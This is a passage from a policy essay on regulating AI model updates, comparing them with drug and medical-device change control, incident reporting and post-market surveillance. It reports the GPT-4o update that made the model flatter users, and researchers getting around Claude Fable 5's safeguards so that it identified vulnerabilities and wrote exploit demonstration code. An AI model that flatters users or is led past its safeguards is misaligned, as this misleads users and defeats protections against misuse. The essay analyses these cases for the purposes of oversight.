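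The code would probably not have stopped the GPT-4o update either. Public mental health is among the broader concerns that companies must consider, but flattering individual users does not fit easily into any of the four named risks. Measure 7.6 also applies only when a company has reasonable grounds to believe its earlier case for safety no longer holds, but OpenAI expected a subtle change and had good test results.

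The rules are also still new, having begun to apply in August 2025. Under the timetable in *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, a notice from Portugal's trade agency AICEP, the AI Office could enforce them from August 2026 for new models and from August 2027 for models that were already on the market.

A separate test applies when one company modifies another's model. Under guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025, the modifier takes on a provider's duties if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 calculations, the threshold would be 10^25. Hardly any fine-tuning comes close to that. The threshold spares small firms from duties they could not meet, but it does not measure how much a modification changes a model's behaviour, and a little fine-tuning can change it a great deal.

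### American state laws and company policies

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations. Developers must publish a transparency report before or when they release a new covered model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The law does not define a substantial modification, but it requires each large developer to explain in a published safety framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report. New York has amended its RAISE Act to follow California's law closely.

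A company could therefore set a high bar for itself and still comply, as long as it published it. Publication at least lets outsiders compare companies and criticise a definition that leaves out, say, new tools. The reports go to the public, and no official has to accept them before the release.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that company safety policies served as a foundation for state laws and the EU's rules. Those policies have used several kinds of trigger for testing models. Until February 2026, Anthropic promised a comprehensive assessment when a model performed as if it had at least four times the effective computing power of the last one assessed, or when six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Effective computing power also counts improvements in training methods. Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024,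 aimed for an evaluation after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

Ten updates may each look too small to matter but together produce a very different model. The time limits in these policies help catch this cumulative change, which testing each update separately can miss. The FDA addresses the same problem in tablets by limiting total change.

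OpenAI's framework of April 2025 relies more on judgment. It requires an assessment for every new frontier model and for significant changes in how the company offers an existing one, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it. Incremental updates also require an assessment if they bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability. Staff can discover an unexpected gain only by testing, so this requirement works only if they run at least a quick check on every update.

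Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, relies on Risk Reports and includes rules for their timing and for external review. When Anthropic introduced these reports in February, it planned to publish one every three to six months. A regular report can cover everything that changed since the last one, but a change made the day after a report may not be covered until the next one, months later.

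All of these policies focus on catastrophic risks and what a model can do. The April update made GPT-4o more flattering without making it more capable, so it would not have set off a capability trigger.

### The federal government's 30 days

No federal law requires testing of AI models before release. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created a voluntary process. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the text of the order, directs officials to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order cannot be used as a basis for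 compulsory licensing.

An earlier draft allowed 90 days. LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity* reports that Trump had planned to sign that draft on 21 May but rejected it after talking to David Sacks, his former adviser on AI. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that some people in the industry had wanted the period cut to 14 days.

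The order applies to models under development and does not mention updates to models already on sale. A new snapshot could count as a model under development, but a new tool, filter or system prompt for an existing model probably would not, even though scaffolds and tools can greatly increase what a model can do.

Officials had until 1 August to finish a framework that would set the details. They met the deadline, but the White House would not reveal what the framework contained or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). CBS News reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September, so the public cannot tell whether it covers updates. Companies at a White House meeting on 4 August did learn that it exempts open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*).

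The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned that officials might use the review period to extract concessions from companies, and that a secret threshold would let them widen the review without notice. The government had already shown in June how much pressure it could apply.

### Fable 5 leaves and returns

Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability.

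On 12 June, the government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it could not check its users' nationality in real time. Anthropic then trained a new safety classifier, which it says blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tested both the old and new safeguards. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline.

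In exchange, Anthropic agreed to tell the government about malicious use of its models, to take the initiative in searching for security risks, and to contribute to standards for later models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*).

This is the closest American case to how a regulator handles a faulty drug. The government took a product off the market, the maker changed it, government scientists tested the change, and the product came back. The change was an update to the system layer, a kind of update that the executive order does not mention. But there was no published standard that Fable 5 had failed or that the new classifier had to meet.

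It is also unclear how much danger the suspension prevented. Anthropic reports that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic stands to benefit from these findings, but anyone with access to those models could check them.

The new classifier also blocks a larger number of harmless requests during ordinary programming. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and users receive a notice. A programmer who returned to Fable 5 in July could still have found it less useful than in June, although its name was the same.

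Anthropic has since promised the government early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security. It also promised to share new safeguards it builds after a serious failure, so that officials can test them. The second promise covers one kind of update, but it is voluntary and applies to one company.

On 29 September, six companies made a broader set of promises by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general). Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, describe the commitments as voluntary. In December, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. An auditor who stays with a company could check updates as they arrive, which a single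 30-day review cannot do. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

### How many reviews would be under way at once

Whether a regulator could review every change depends partly on simple arithmetic. If a company submits versions at a steady rate and each review takes the same time, then:

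reviews in progress = review time ÷ time between releases

The table applies this to three rates of release. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), 84 days after Fable 5. OpenAI has recently averaged 67 days between flagship models. The last row represents a company that changes something important every week. The review times are the 30 days in the executive order, the 90 days in the rejected draft, and 300 days, close to the ten months the FDA allows for a standard review of a new drug.

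| Time between releases | 30-day review | 90-day review | 300-day review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 days | 0.4 | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| 67 days | 0.4 | 1.3 | 4.5 |
| 7 days | 4.3 | 12.9 | 42.9 |

If the figure is below one, the regulator usually finishes with one version before the next arrives, but above one, the reviews overlap. With a 90-day review, OpenAI would submit its next flagship about three weeks before it received a decision on the last one. With a 300-day review, it would have four or five flagships waiting at any time, and would have built several better ones by the time each reached the public.

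If the regulator has enough staff to review several versions at once, each release is delayed, but versions still come out 67 days apart. A backlog can form when the regulator has to review them one at a time. A single team that needed 30 days for each weekly change would complete about 12 reviews in a year in which the company submitted 52, leaving about 40 changes waiting at the end of the year.

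Reviewing only major releases looks manageable. If the six signatories of the White House accord each released a flagship every 67 days, fewer than three versions would be under review at a time with 30-day reviews, and about eight with 90-day reviews. In Europe, 5 to 15 companies releasing at that pace would submit between 27 and 82 models a year. The chairs of the European code recommended that the Commission expand its AI safety unit to 100 people, which would allow more than a year of one person's work for each model, even with 82 models. Counting every size and variant could triple the workload, since Anthropic alone released 15 models in less than 11 months of 2026.

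A regulator could not fully review every weekly change without a very large staff or a long queue, but it could give full reviews only to those that matter. If one weekly change in ten needed a full review and each review took 90 days, an average of 1.3 reviews would be under way at a time, the same as for OpenAI's flagships.

### The argument over approval and speed

Castro, of the Center for Data Innovation, argues that federal reviewers are too slow, citing reviews of five to nine years for new aircraft. He would be right if AI reviews took that long, because 27 to 49 generations of OpenAI's flagship model would be under review at once. His objection is much weaker against a 30-day review of major releases, which would delay each flagship by less than half the usual time between flagship releases.

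Delay can also cause harm. Scholars at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, have long argued, in criticizing the FDA, that patients also die when a useful drug arrives late, but that nobody can identify those it would have saved. The same argument applies to an AI system that finds security flaws for the people who have to fix them. The suspension of Mythos 5 took such a tool away from defenders for at least two weeks.

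People who favour compulsory review reply that it need not apply to every change. The FDA does not review every alteration to a tablet, and European rules require a new assessment only for material changes to a model. One supporter, Anthropic, wants mandatory testing and would accept letting the government block dangerous models, according to 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Anthropic has a commercial interest in requiring such reviews, because a large company can afford them more easily than a small rival. But it has also lost more than most from the lack of clear rules.

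In 2026, the US government has intervened in AI releases without a formal approval system. In late June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, and officials decided case by case who could have access. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University said that a company cannot really refuse to cooperate once the White House considers its model a security risk. Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House to ask what criteria it used. Critics of formal approval therefore have to compare it with these improvised interventions, which also cause delay and are impossible for companies to plan for.

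The harder question for supporters is how to tell which changes are material. OpenAI thought its April update was minor, and small changes to training or settings can have large effects. A rule that depends on the company's expectations will miss changes with unexpected effects, which are the ones where outside review would be most useful.

A better rule would require the company to run a quick, fixed set of tests on every change and send the regulator any change that moved the results too far. This would have caught the GPT-4o update only if the set had included a test for flattery, but a regulator could add one afterwards for every company. The tests would also have to compare behaviour under the settings customers use, because a model can pass with reasoning switched on and fail with it off. Medical device regulators have gone further and let makers agree some later changes with them in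 advance.

Someone also has to check how companies classify their changes. The FDA has 30 days to object that a moderate change to a drug is really a major one. None of the European, state or federal rules for AI includes a similar check. A shorter period might be practical for AI, because reading a notice takes far less work than reviewing a model. If the regulator had two working days to object to each weekly change, it would rarely have more than one notice per company to review at a time.

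Safety fixes need a faster route. If OpenAI had needed permission to change GPT-4o's system prompt that Sunday night, millions of people would have gone on using the flattering version while the company waited. AI companies could make an urgent fix or return to an earlier snapshot immediately and notify the regulator at the same time, as drug makers do when they strengthen a warning. The regulator would still have to review the fix afterwards, because a safeguard can have side effects, as Anthropic's classifier did.

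The case for review before release is strongest where a company cannot undo the damage. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in a day, so a few days of flattery may be an acceptable tradeoff for quick updates, though perhaps not to the family of someone the model encouraged to do something reckless. Nobody can take back downloaded weights or instructions for a weapon. By that reasoning, open-weight models need testing before release more than hosted ones do, but the White House framework exempts them. The exemption is easier to defend while open models are less capable than the closed ones under review, but it would become dangerous if an open model reached the capability level at which the government pulled Fable 5.

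## Finding harm while the product keeps changing

Testing before release misses some harms because they are too rare, too slow to appear or too unexpected. Regulators look for these by collecting and analysing evidence of harm after a product is in use, which is called post-market surveillance or, for drugs, also pharmacovigilance. Finding a drug's harms this way often takes years, which is tolerable partly because the drug stays the same in the meantime.

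### From a doctor's report to a new label

Suppose a patient's liver fails two weeks after he starts taking a new antibiotic. His doctor suspects the drug and reports the case to the FDA or to the manufacturer, which has to forward it to the FDA. The FDA has been handling about 6 million reports a year, on products ranging from vaccines to animal food. In March 2026 it began merging its seven databases into one, which publishes reports in real time instead of every three months.

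One report is weak evidence, since people who take antibiotics are already ill. FDA staff therefore search the database for signals. A signal is information that suggests a new causal link between a drug and an event and is strong enough to be worth checking, to shorten the definition in *Signals of adverse drug reactions communicated by pharmacovigilance stakeholders*. One statistical flag is the proportional reporting ratio:

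PRR = a/(a + b) ÷ c/(c + d)

Here a is the number of reports about the drug that mention the reaction, and b is the number that don't, while c and d are the same counts for all other drugs. If 30 of the antibiotic's 1,000 reports (3%) mention liver failure, compared with 1% of reports about other drugs, the ratio is 3. The breast-cancer drug ribociclib has a ratio of 8.43 for a disturbance of the heart's rhythm, according to *Regulatory challenges and current policy for cardiotoxicity detection in oncology drug development*.

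A high ratio shows only that people report the reaction unusually often with that drug. Press coverage can raise it, and the formula doesn't include how many people took the drug without trouble. FDA staff therefore examine the signal further, sometimes with a study in a large database such as the Sentinel System, which draws on insurance and medical records. If they conclude that the drug is associated with the harm, they can require a new warning, restrict the drug's use, ask for more data or, in rare cases, take it off the market. The agency lists new signals every quarter in *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* and stresses that a listing is not a finding that the drug caused the harm.

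Under the change-control rule in the eCFR, a drug maker with new information can add or strengthen a warning as soon as the FDA receives its supplement, provided the evidence of a causal link is good enough for a label. FDA staff review the change afterwards. Changing the summary at the top of the label or weakening a warning requires approval first.

*Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (2022) followed 603 signals that the FDA published between 2008 and 2019. The agency had resolved 413 of them by December 2021, and 78% of those led to action, nearly always a label change. The study also looked for published research on the 2014 and 2015 signals. It found research on 57 resolved signals, but that research supported the FDA's action in only 17 cases. The agency either had evidence that it did not publish or acted on limited evidence.

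Doctors' reports are often the first evidence that a drug causes harm. About two thirds of the FDA's major safety actions in 2009 relied on such reports, according to *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials*. But they are poor evidence, and KFF Health News' *Nearly 1 In 3 Recent FDA Drug Approvals* lists the usual complaints: nobody verifies the reports, many are late or incomplete, and too few people send them.

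### How long the drug system takes

Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 71 (32%) later received an FDA safety communication or a new boxed warning (the most prominent kind), or were withdrawn over safety; only three were withdrawn. The median time from approval to the first safety event was 4.2 years.

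In February 2026, Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues reported in *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* on whether a 2007 law that strengthened the FDA's powers had made the agency faster. Of the 560 drugs they studied, all approved from 2001 to 2019, 23% had a similar event. Among drugs with an event in their first five years, the median time to that event fell from 3.1 years before the law to 1.8 years after it. But those medians leave out harms that took longer than five years to find. When the researchers compared all the drugs and adjusted for differences between them, the change in timing was not statistically significant.

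For cancer drugs given accelerated approval, which the FDA grants on early evidence, the median time to a safety action was 2.2 years in a study by Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*. The study also counted ordinary new warnings, which likely made this figure shorter. A reasonable summary is two to four years, with some actions taking much longer.

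All these studies measure the time to official action, but someone may have recognised the harm earlier. The antibiotic telithromycin went on sale in the United States in April 2004. The FDA issued an advisory about severe liver injury 21 months later, and the label gained a warning five months after that. *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions*, which gives these dates, also examined delays in reports reaching the agency. A statistical signal for muscle breakdown with the cholesterol drug rosuvastatin appeared five to seven months after launch. If every report had arrived within 15 days of the reaction, the signal would have appeared within about a month.

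Drug labels change much more often than drugs do. Among 382 drugs approved between 1997 and 2016, those that went through the standard route averaged 0.68 safety-related label changes a year, or about seven in a decade. Each revision adds to what doctors know about an unchanged drug.

### Rare harms in small trials and large populations

If a harm affects a proportion p of patients, the chance that a trial of n patients contains no case is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance at 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A trial of 3,000 patients that finds no liver failure is still compatible with a risk of 1 in 1,000. If two million people then took the drug, 2,000 could suffer liver failure.

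KFF Health News cites earlier research by Downing's group at Yale, which found that most of the main trials behind drug approvals had fewer than 1,000 patients and lasted six months or less. If a side effect doesn't appear in a trial of 1,000 patients, its true risk could still be about 1 in 333. A six-month trial would also have ended before the typical patient harmed by Eprex became anaemic.

A popular AI system has enough users for even rare harms to occur within a week. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in April 2025. A harm that affected one user in a million each week would cause about 500 cases a week, and a trial release to 1% of users would produce about five in the first week. These cases help detect the harm only if somebody recognises them as harm, reports them and traces them to the right version.

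Harm from an AI system is hardest to recognize when the same harm is already common for other reasons. Suppose that 100 in every million people have a mental health crisis in a given week for reasons unrelated to AI. Among 500 million users, that makes 50,000 crises a week, and the total would vary by about 220 from week to week through chance alone. A new version that caused 500 more a week would be just detectable if someone recorded every crisis. If people reported only one crisis in a hundred, the provider would see about 500 reports in a normal week, give or take 22, and the update would add about five, too few to notice.

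The red cell aplasia that Eprex caused was much easier to spot because the condition is otherwise very rare. A rare and distinctive harm from an AI system would also be easier to spot, but many of the suspected harms of chatbots, such as bad decisions and worsening delusions, occur without them too.

### Detection lag and version life

Detection lag is the time from a version's release to the point at which someone recognises a harm and traces it to that version. A simple model shows why it matters how this compares with version life. If people use a version equally throughout its life, then:

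share of use before detection = min(1, detection lag ÷ version life)

The table is only an illustration. For the drug, it uses Downing's median and an assumed 20 years on sale. The 58-day version resembles Gemini 3.7 Flash, and the 13-month version resembles the retired Claude models from 2025.

| Product | Detection lag | Life | Share of use before detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 4.2 years | 20 years | 21% |
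| AI version | 3 days | 58 days | 5% |
| AI version | 30 days | 58 days | 52% |
| AI version | 120 days | 58 days | 100% |
| AI version kept for longer | 120 days | 13 months | 30% |

At 100%, the discovery comes too late to protect anyone from that version. It may still help users of the next version, but only if that version has the same fault, and someone would have to check that separately.

In one respect, the model makes AI compare too favorably with drugs. Doctors usually take up a new drug gradually. If its use grew steadily from zero over the 20 years, only about 4% of that use would occur before the harm was detected. An AI provider can switch everyone to a new version within days by moving an alias or updating a chatbot, so use is heavy from the start.

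A harm can affect many people even if only a small share of an AI system's use occurs before the harm is detected. If a system has 500 million weekly users and a harm affects one in a million of them each week, a three-day delay in detection means about 214 cases, and a 30-day delay means more than 2,100. A drug with a much larger share of its use before detection could harm fewer people, because fewer people take it.

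The three-day lag is realistic for an obvious fault, such as the flattery in GPT-4o, which OpenAI recognised over a weekend. Two episodes at Anthropic show that the 30-day lag is realistic too.

### Six faults at Anthropic

The three infrastructure faults that degraded Claude in 2025 overlapped. Anthropic's public notice about the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), dates the first, the routing error, to 5 August, when a small share of Sonnet 4 requests began to get worse answers. The error peaked on 31 August, according to InfoQ (2025). On 25 August, a misconfigured server began to corrupt text from three models. At about the same time, a hidden bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for a chip, started to affect Haiku 3.5.

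Users began complaining in early August. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that these complaints were at first hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and that the company began investigating only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. On 12 September, 38 days after the first fault began, Anthropic announced that it had found the causes.

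Anthropic runs Claude on several kinds of chip, and each fault had different symptoms on different platforms. The company called the result a "confusing mix of reports". None of the faults changed a model's name, so sorting the complaints by model would have put two or three different faults under Sonnet 4, along with complaints from dissatisfied users whose requests had gone through normally.

Something similar happened in 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces weeks of complaints to three changes in the system layer:

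| Change | Purpose | Unwanted effect | Dates | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | Shorter waits | Less intelligent answers | 4 March to 7 April | 34 days |
| Deleting old reasoning from sessions left idle for an hour | Cheaper, faster restarts | A bug kept deleting it, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive | 26 March to 10 April | 15 days |
| A system prompt instruction limiting the length of answers | Less wordy answers | Worse code | 16 to 20 April | 4 days |

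Again, the complaints started early and looked like ordinary grumbling. Anthropic's staff could not reproduce the problems at first, partly because some of them were not using the public build. Two unrelated experiments also hid the deletion bug during their tests. The length limit had passed several weeks of internal testing. Staff found its effect only when they removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop.

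Customers did some of the investigating. LeadDev reported that one customer, Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 of her own session files and concluded that Claude had stopped reading files before editing them. Fortune (2026) reported that some users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response to their complaints. Anthropic said that users who sent specific, reproducible examples had made the fixes possible.

Both accounts come from Anthropic, which had an interest in saying that it never degrades its models on purpose. But they are detailed and unflattering, and no drug regulator would get such an account from anyone outside the company. They also describe relatively easy cases. Programmers notice bad code quickly and complain in detail, and Anthropic could examine its own servers. Harm would probably take longer to trace if users did not recognise it and the provider was less forthcoming.

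Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. For changes that might make the model less capable, it has promised gradual releases and a waiting period. Gradual releases help with safety, and they also help trace harm to a particular change, because users who do not yet have the change serve as a comparison group.

### Rollback and recall

Once an AI provider recognises a fault, it can act faster than a drug company because it doesn't have to contact pharmacies or ask users to return anything. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o in about a day, and Anthropic removed the length limit as soon as its broader tests revealed the problem. France took almost six months to announce that the old Levothyrox would be available again.

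However, rollback shortens only the last step. Anthropic could have restored the higher reasoning effort on any day in March, but doing so took 34 days because staff first tried to make the setting easier to find, and most users left it unchanged. The old version also has to be available and safe to return to, which it may not be if the update fixed a security flaw. The bad code that Claude Code wrote in those weeks stayed in customers' products until somebody found it.

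None of this works for downloaded weights. A developer cannot take them back and can only publish a warning and a corrected model. Companies that host the model can withdraw it from their own services, but that protects only the people who use it there. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling AI models in use. It finds that commercial technology already exists for fifteen of them, but this finding applies to models on major providers' servers. The paper treats models that people run on their own hardware as a gap in coverage.

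Drug recalls are imperfect too, since some patients never hear of them. But a faulty batch of tablets eventually runs out or expires, while a copy of a model's weights works as well after ten years as on the first day.

### Harms that span several versions

Suppose that long conversations with a chatbot gradually isolate some users from their families, and that the effect takes 11 months to become serious, as the anaemia from Eprex typically did. In that time, a ChatGPT user might have talked to five successive flagship models. A psychiatrist who then saw the user could not tell whether the first model had started the problem, a later one had made it worse, or the total time spent chatting mattered more than the model.

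It would also be hard to show statistically that one version caused harm, because researchers would need to compare people who used it with similar people who did not. American patients who stayed on other brands of epoetin provided that comparison for Eprex. When a provider moves everyone to a new model in the same week, there is no such group, and any rise in harm could be due to the season or the news instead. A provider could create a comparison group by leaving a random sample of users on the old version for several months. That would be ethical only while the provider did not know which version was better, and it would mean running old models for longer.

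Harm from software can also take months to appear. The coding assistant might write a login page with a security hole in January, and a thief might not find it until December. The small firm's records would show when the code was added, but probably not which snapshot, prompt and tools the assistant was using that day. The provider may have retired the snapshot by then, so nobody outside the provider could test whether it tends to make the same mistake.

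The provider's logs could fill much of this gap. For a hosted model, they can record every request and answer, along with the time, snapshot, system prompt, tools and server. They also show how many people used each version, a count that the FDA's database of reports lacks for drugs. If Anthropic suspects one server, it can compare that server's answers with the rest.

Logs do not show what happened after the conversation. A provider can see that its chatbot encouraged someone to stop taking a medicine, but not whether the person stopped or fell ill. Even for medical AI tools that make a single, checkable prediction, the true outcomes are often late, costly to obtain or missing, as Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*. They add that average performance can hide a decline for one group of patients,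 and cite a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for monitoring after release. Their paper excludes chatbots, for which nobody can list in advance the outcomes to check.

Privacy limits what a provider can do with its logs. People tell chatbots about their health, marriages and debts, and Ansari points out that monitoring individual requests intrudes on users in a way that monitoring a training run does not. Deleting conversations quickly protects users but destroys evidence of harms that develop slowly. A provider could reduce this conflict by deleting the text of each conversation and keeping only a short technical record of the date, model snapshot, prompt version and tools. A user who later reported a harm could quote the record's number.

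A public reporting system would also help, because people outside the provider notice most harms. Carpenter and Ezell mention that a US advisory committee on AI called for one in 2023, with the FDA's system as a reference point.

### European deadlines for serious incidents

Signatories of the EU's code of practice for the most capable models have to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets a deadline for each kind:

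| Incident that the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

A company must report an incident once it reasonably suspects that the model was involved, without waiting for proof. It must look for incidents in police reports, the press, social media and research, and tell users and other companies how to report them. After the first report, it must send updates at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, then a final report within 60 days.

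These deadlines are short by the standards of drug regulation, but each one starts only when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. If that takes 120 days, a 15-day deadline brings the total to 135 days, by which time a version with a 58-day life has been gone for 11 weeks. The deadlines usefully stop a company from delaying reports of what it knows, but they do little to shorten the time it takes to find out.

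The first report must name the model and describe the harm and the chain of events as far as the company knows them. The root cause analysis can follow. The experts who drafted the code expected this analysis to be difficult, and warned that the relevant information is often scattered and "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before the company hears of an incident. They therefore asked companies to set up record-keeping in advance. Companies must keep the information they gather about incidents for at least five years, but this rule does not require them to keep every log in case it becomes relevant.

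The code also defines post-market monitoring as ending when the company stops offering the model. That suits a product sold for decades, but if an AI version lasts two months, most slow harms would emerge after monitoring had officially ended, unless the company treated the next version as the same model.

Faults like Anthropic's would rarely qualify as serious incidents, because worse code is usually a nuisance and seldom causes harm such as a power grid failure. The public would therefore still depend on the company's willingness to explain what went wrong.

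### Versions or families

Because each version is in use only briefly, regulators could monitor a whole family of models, such as every version of Claude Sonnet, instead of each version separately. Reports of harm would then accumulate for years, as they do for a drug. But pooling reports works only for comparable products, as Carpenter and Ezell stressed, and successive versions may not be comparable.

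Combining complaints about successive snapshots of an AI system can hide a fault in one of them. Suppose that four snapshots would each normally attract six complaints of a certain kind, but one is faulty and attracts 18. That is three times the normal number for one snapshot, but the total for all four is 36, only one and a half times the normal 24. An analyst who investigates anything above double the normal number would find the fault by counting each snapshot separately, but would miss it if they looked only at the total.

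Now suppose all four snapshots share a fault that doubles the rate of a rarer complaint, from an average of 1.5 per snapshot to 3. Without the fault, a snapshot would still get three or more complaints about one time in five, so no single snapshot looks suspicious. But the family has 12 complaints where six would be normal. A total that high would happen by chance only about one time in fifty, so this time the fault shows up only when the complaints are added together.

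The better method therefore depends on where the fault comes from. Facchini found a preference for elite universities that persisted through every change of model, so pooling would suit a bias of that kind. Flattery in GPT-4o came with one update, so pooling would have diluted the evidence of it. Drug regulators use both methods. The FDA's list of signals can include generic copies along with the original brand, because the molecule is usually responsible for the harm. But investigators could explain the red cell aplasia only by separating Eprex from other brands of epoetin.

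The European code usually treats a "model" as the whole family of versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced, the most widely used and those with few safeguards. This avoids starting over with each snapshot and partly makes up for monitoring ending early. But an incident report need only identify "the model involved", and the requirements don't explicitly mention a snapshot, system prompt or set of tools.

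Pooling reports by model family may also be a mistake. The faults in Claude Code affected users of both Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, but customers who used the same models through the API were unaffected. Pooling all reports about Opus 4.6 would have mixed affected and unaffected users. Grouping reports by product would have pointed to Claude Code as the source.

Nobody knows in advance how reports of a new harm will need to be grouped, so each report should include the model snapshot, the product and the date. The provider should also keep a dated record of changes to the system layer to compare with the reports. Analysts can then group the reports however they need to, which they couldn't do if the reports named only the chatbot.

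## Approving a plan for changes in advance

A regulator that cannot review every change to a product can instead review the company's plan for making changes. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, how it will test each one and what results would be good enough. If the regulator approves the plan, the company can make those changes without asking again, as long as it follows the plan.

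### Drug protocols and flu vaccines

Drug makers can already use this approach to move a change into a lighter tier of change control. Under paragraph (e) of the American rule on drug changes, in the eCFR, a company can submit a protocol, usually called a comparability protocol, for a particular type of manufacturing change. The protocol lists the tests the company will run and the results that would show the change does no harm. If the FDA approves the protocol, it may ask for less paperwork when the company makes a change of that type, because the agreed tests reduce the risk.

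Suppose a tablet's label gives it a shelf life of two years. The company stores production batches for three years and tests them under a protocol that the FDA has approved. If the batches still pass, the company can print a later expiry date and tell the FDA in its next annual report. The FDA agrees to the tests and limits before anyone knows the results, so the company cannot choose favourable tests or limits afterwards.

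Flu vaccines change far more often than tablets. The virus evolves, so the World Health Organization recommends strains for each coming season, and the FDA chooses those for the American market. Manufacturers then use their existing process to make a vaccine from the new strains. The FDA does not ask for new trials of whether the vaccine prevents flu. There would be no time for them, because vaccinations begin only about six months after the strains are chosen. Regulators rely instead on laboratory tests and long experience with the process.

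This usually works, but not always. In April 2010, Australia suspended seasonal flu vaccination for children under five after one product, CSL's Fluvax, caused an unusual number of convulsions with fever. CSL had used its established process with that year's strains. Doctors noticed within weeks because the harm was sudden and alarming, but a slower or subtler harm could have continued all season.

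### Why freezing a medical AI device can do harm

The FDA had authorised more than 1,500 medical devices that use machine learning by June 2026, according to *AEGIS*, a paper on monitoring them. Makers generally lock these devices, so the same input always gives the same output. Locking makes a device easier to evaluate, but the patients, scanners and treatments around it keep changing. *What Makes Artificial Intelligence Exceptional in Health Technology Assessment?* argues that locked devices are not inherently safer, and that they can do more harm than devices that adapt if their training data are out of date.

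For example, *Beyond P-Values* (Chakraborty, 2026) describes how several models that warn hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, began to underestimate the risk for some patients during the COVID-19 pandemic. The models still ranked patients by risk about as well as before, so a common measure of accuracy hardly changed. Reports to the FDA would not reveal this kind of gradual decline either, because it is not a reportable event.

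If a regulator approves only the version of a device it has reviewed, the device cannot improve, but if it allows free updating, patients get versions nobody has checked. Boris Babic and colleagues called this dilemma the "update problem" in the journal *Science* in 2019. They suggested that regulators focus on monitoring risk, particularly changes in the patients a device is used on, changes in how symptoms relate to disease, and cases where very similar patients get different results. The same group warned in a later paper, *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software*, that reviewing updates is even harder when regulators consider how doctors and hospitals use the device.

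### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

The FDA chose a middle course. A predetermined change control plan is a plan, authorised with a medical device, that lists later changes the maker may make without a new application. The agency proposed the idea in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced a December 2024 version with the same title and the same three-part plan. Staff explained in a webinar, the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), that the plans are optional. In the FDA's 2024 version, the parts are:

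| Part of the plan | What the maker sets out |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | A limited number of specific changes, how often they will happen, whether software makes them automatically, and whether every device gets the same version |
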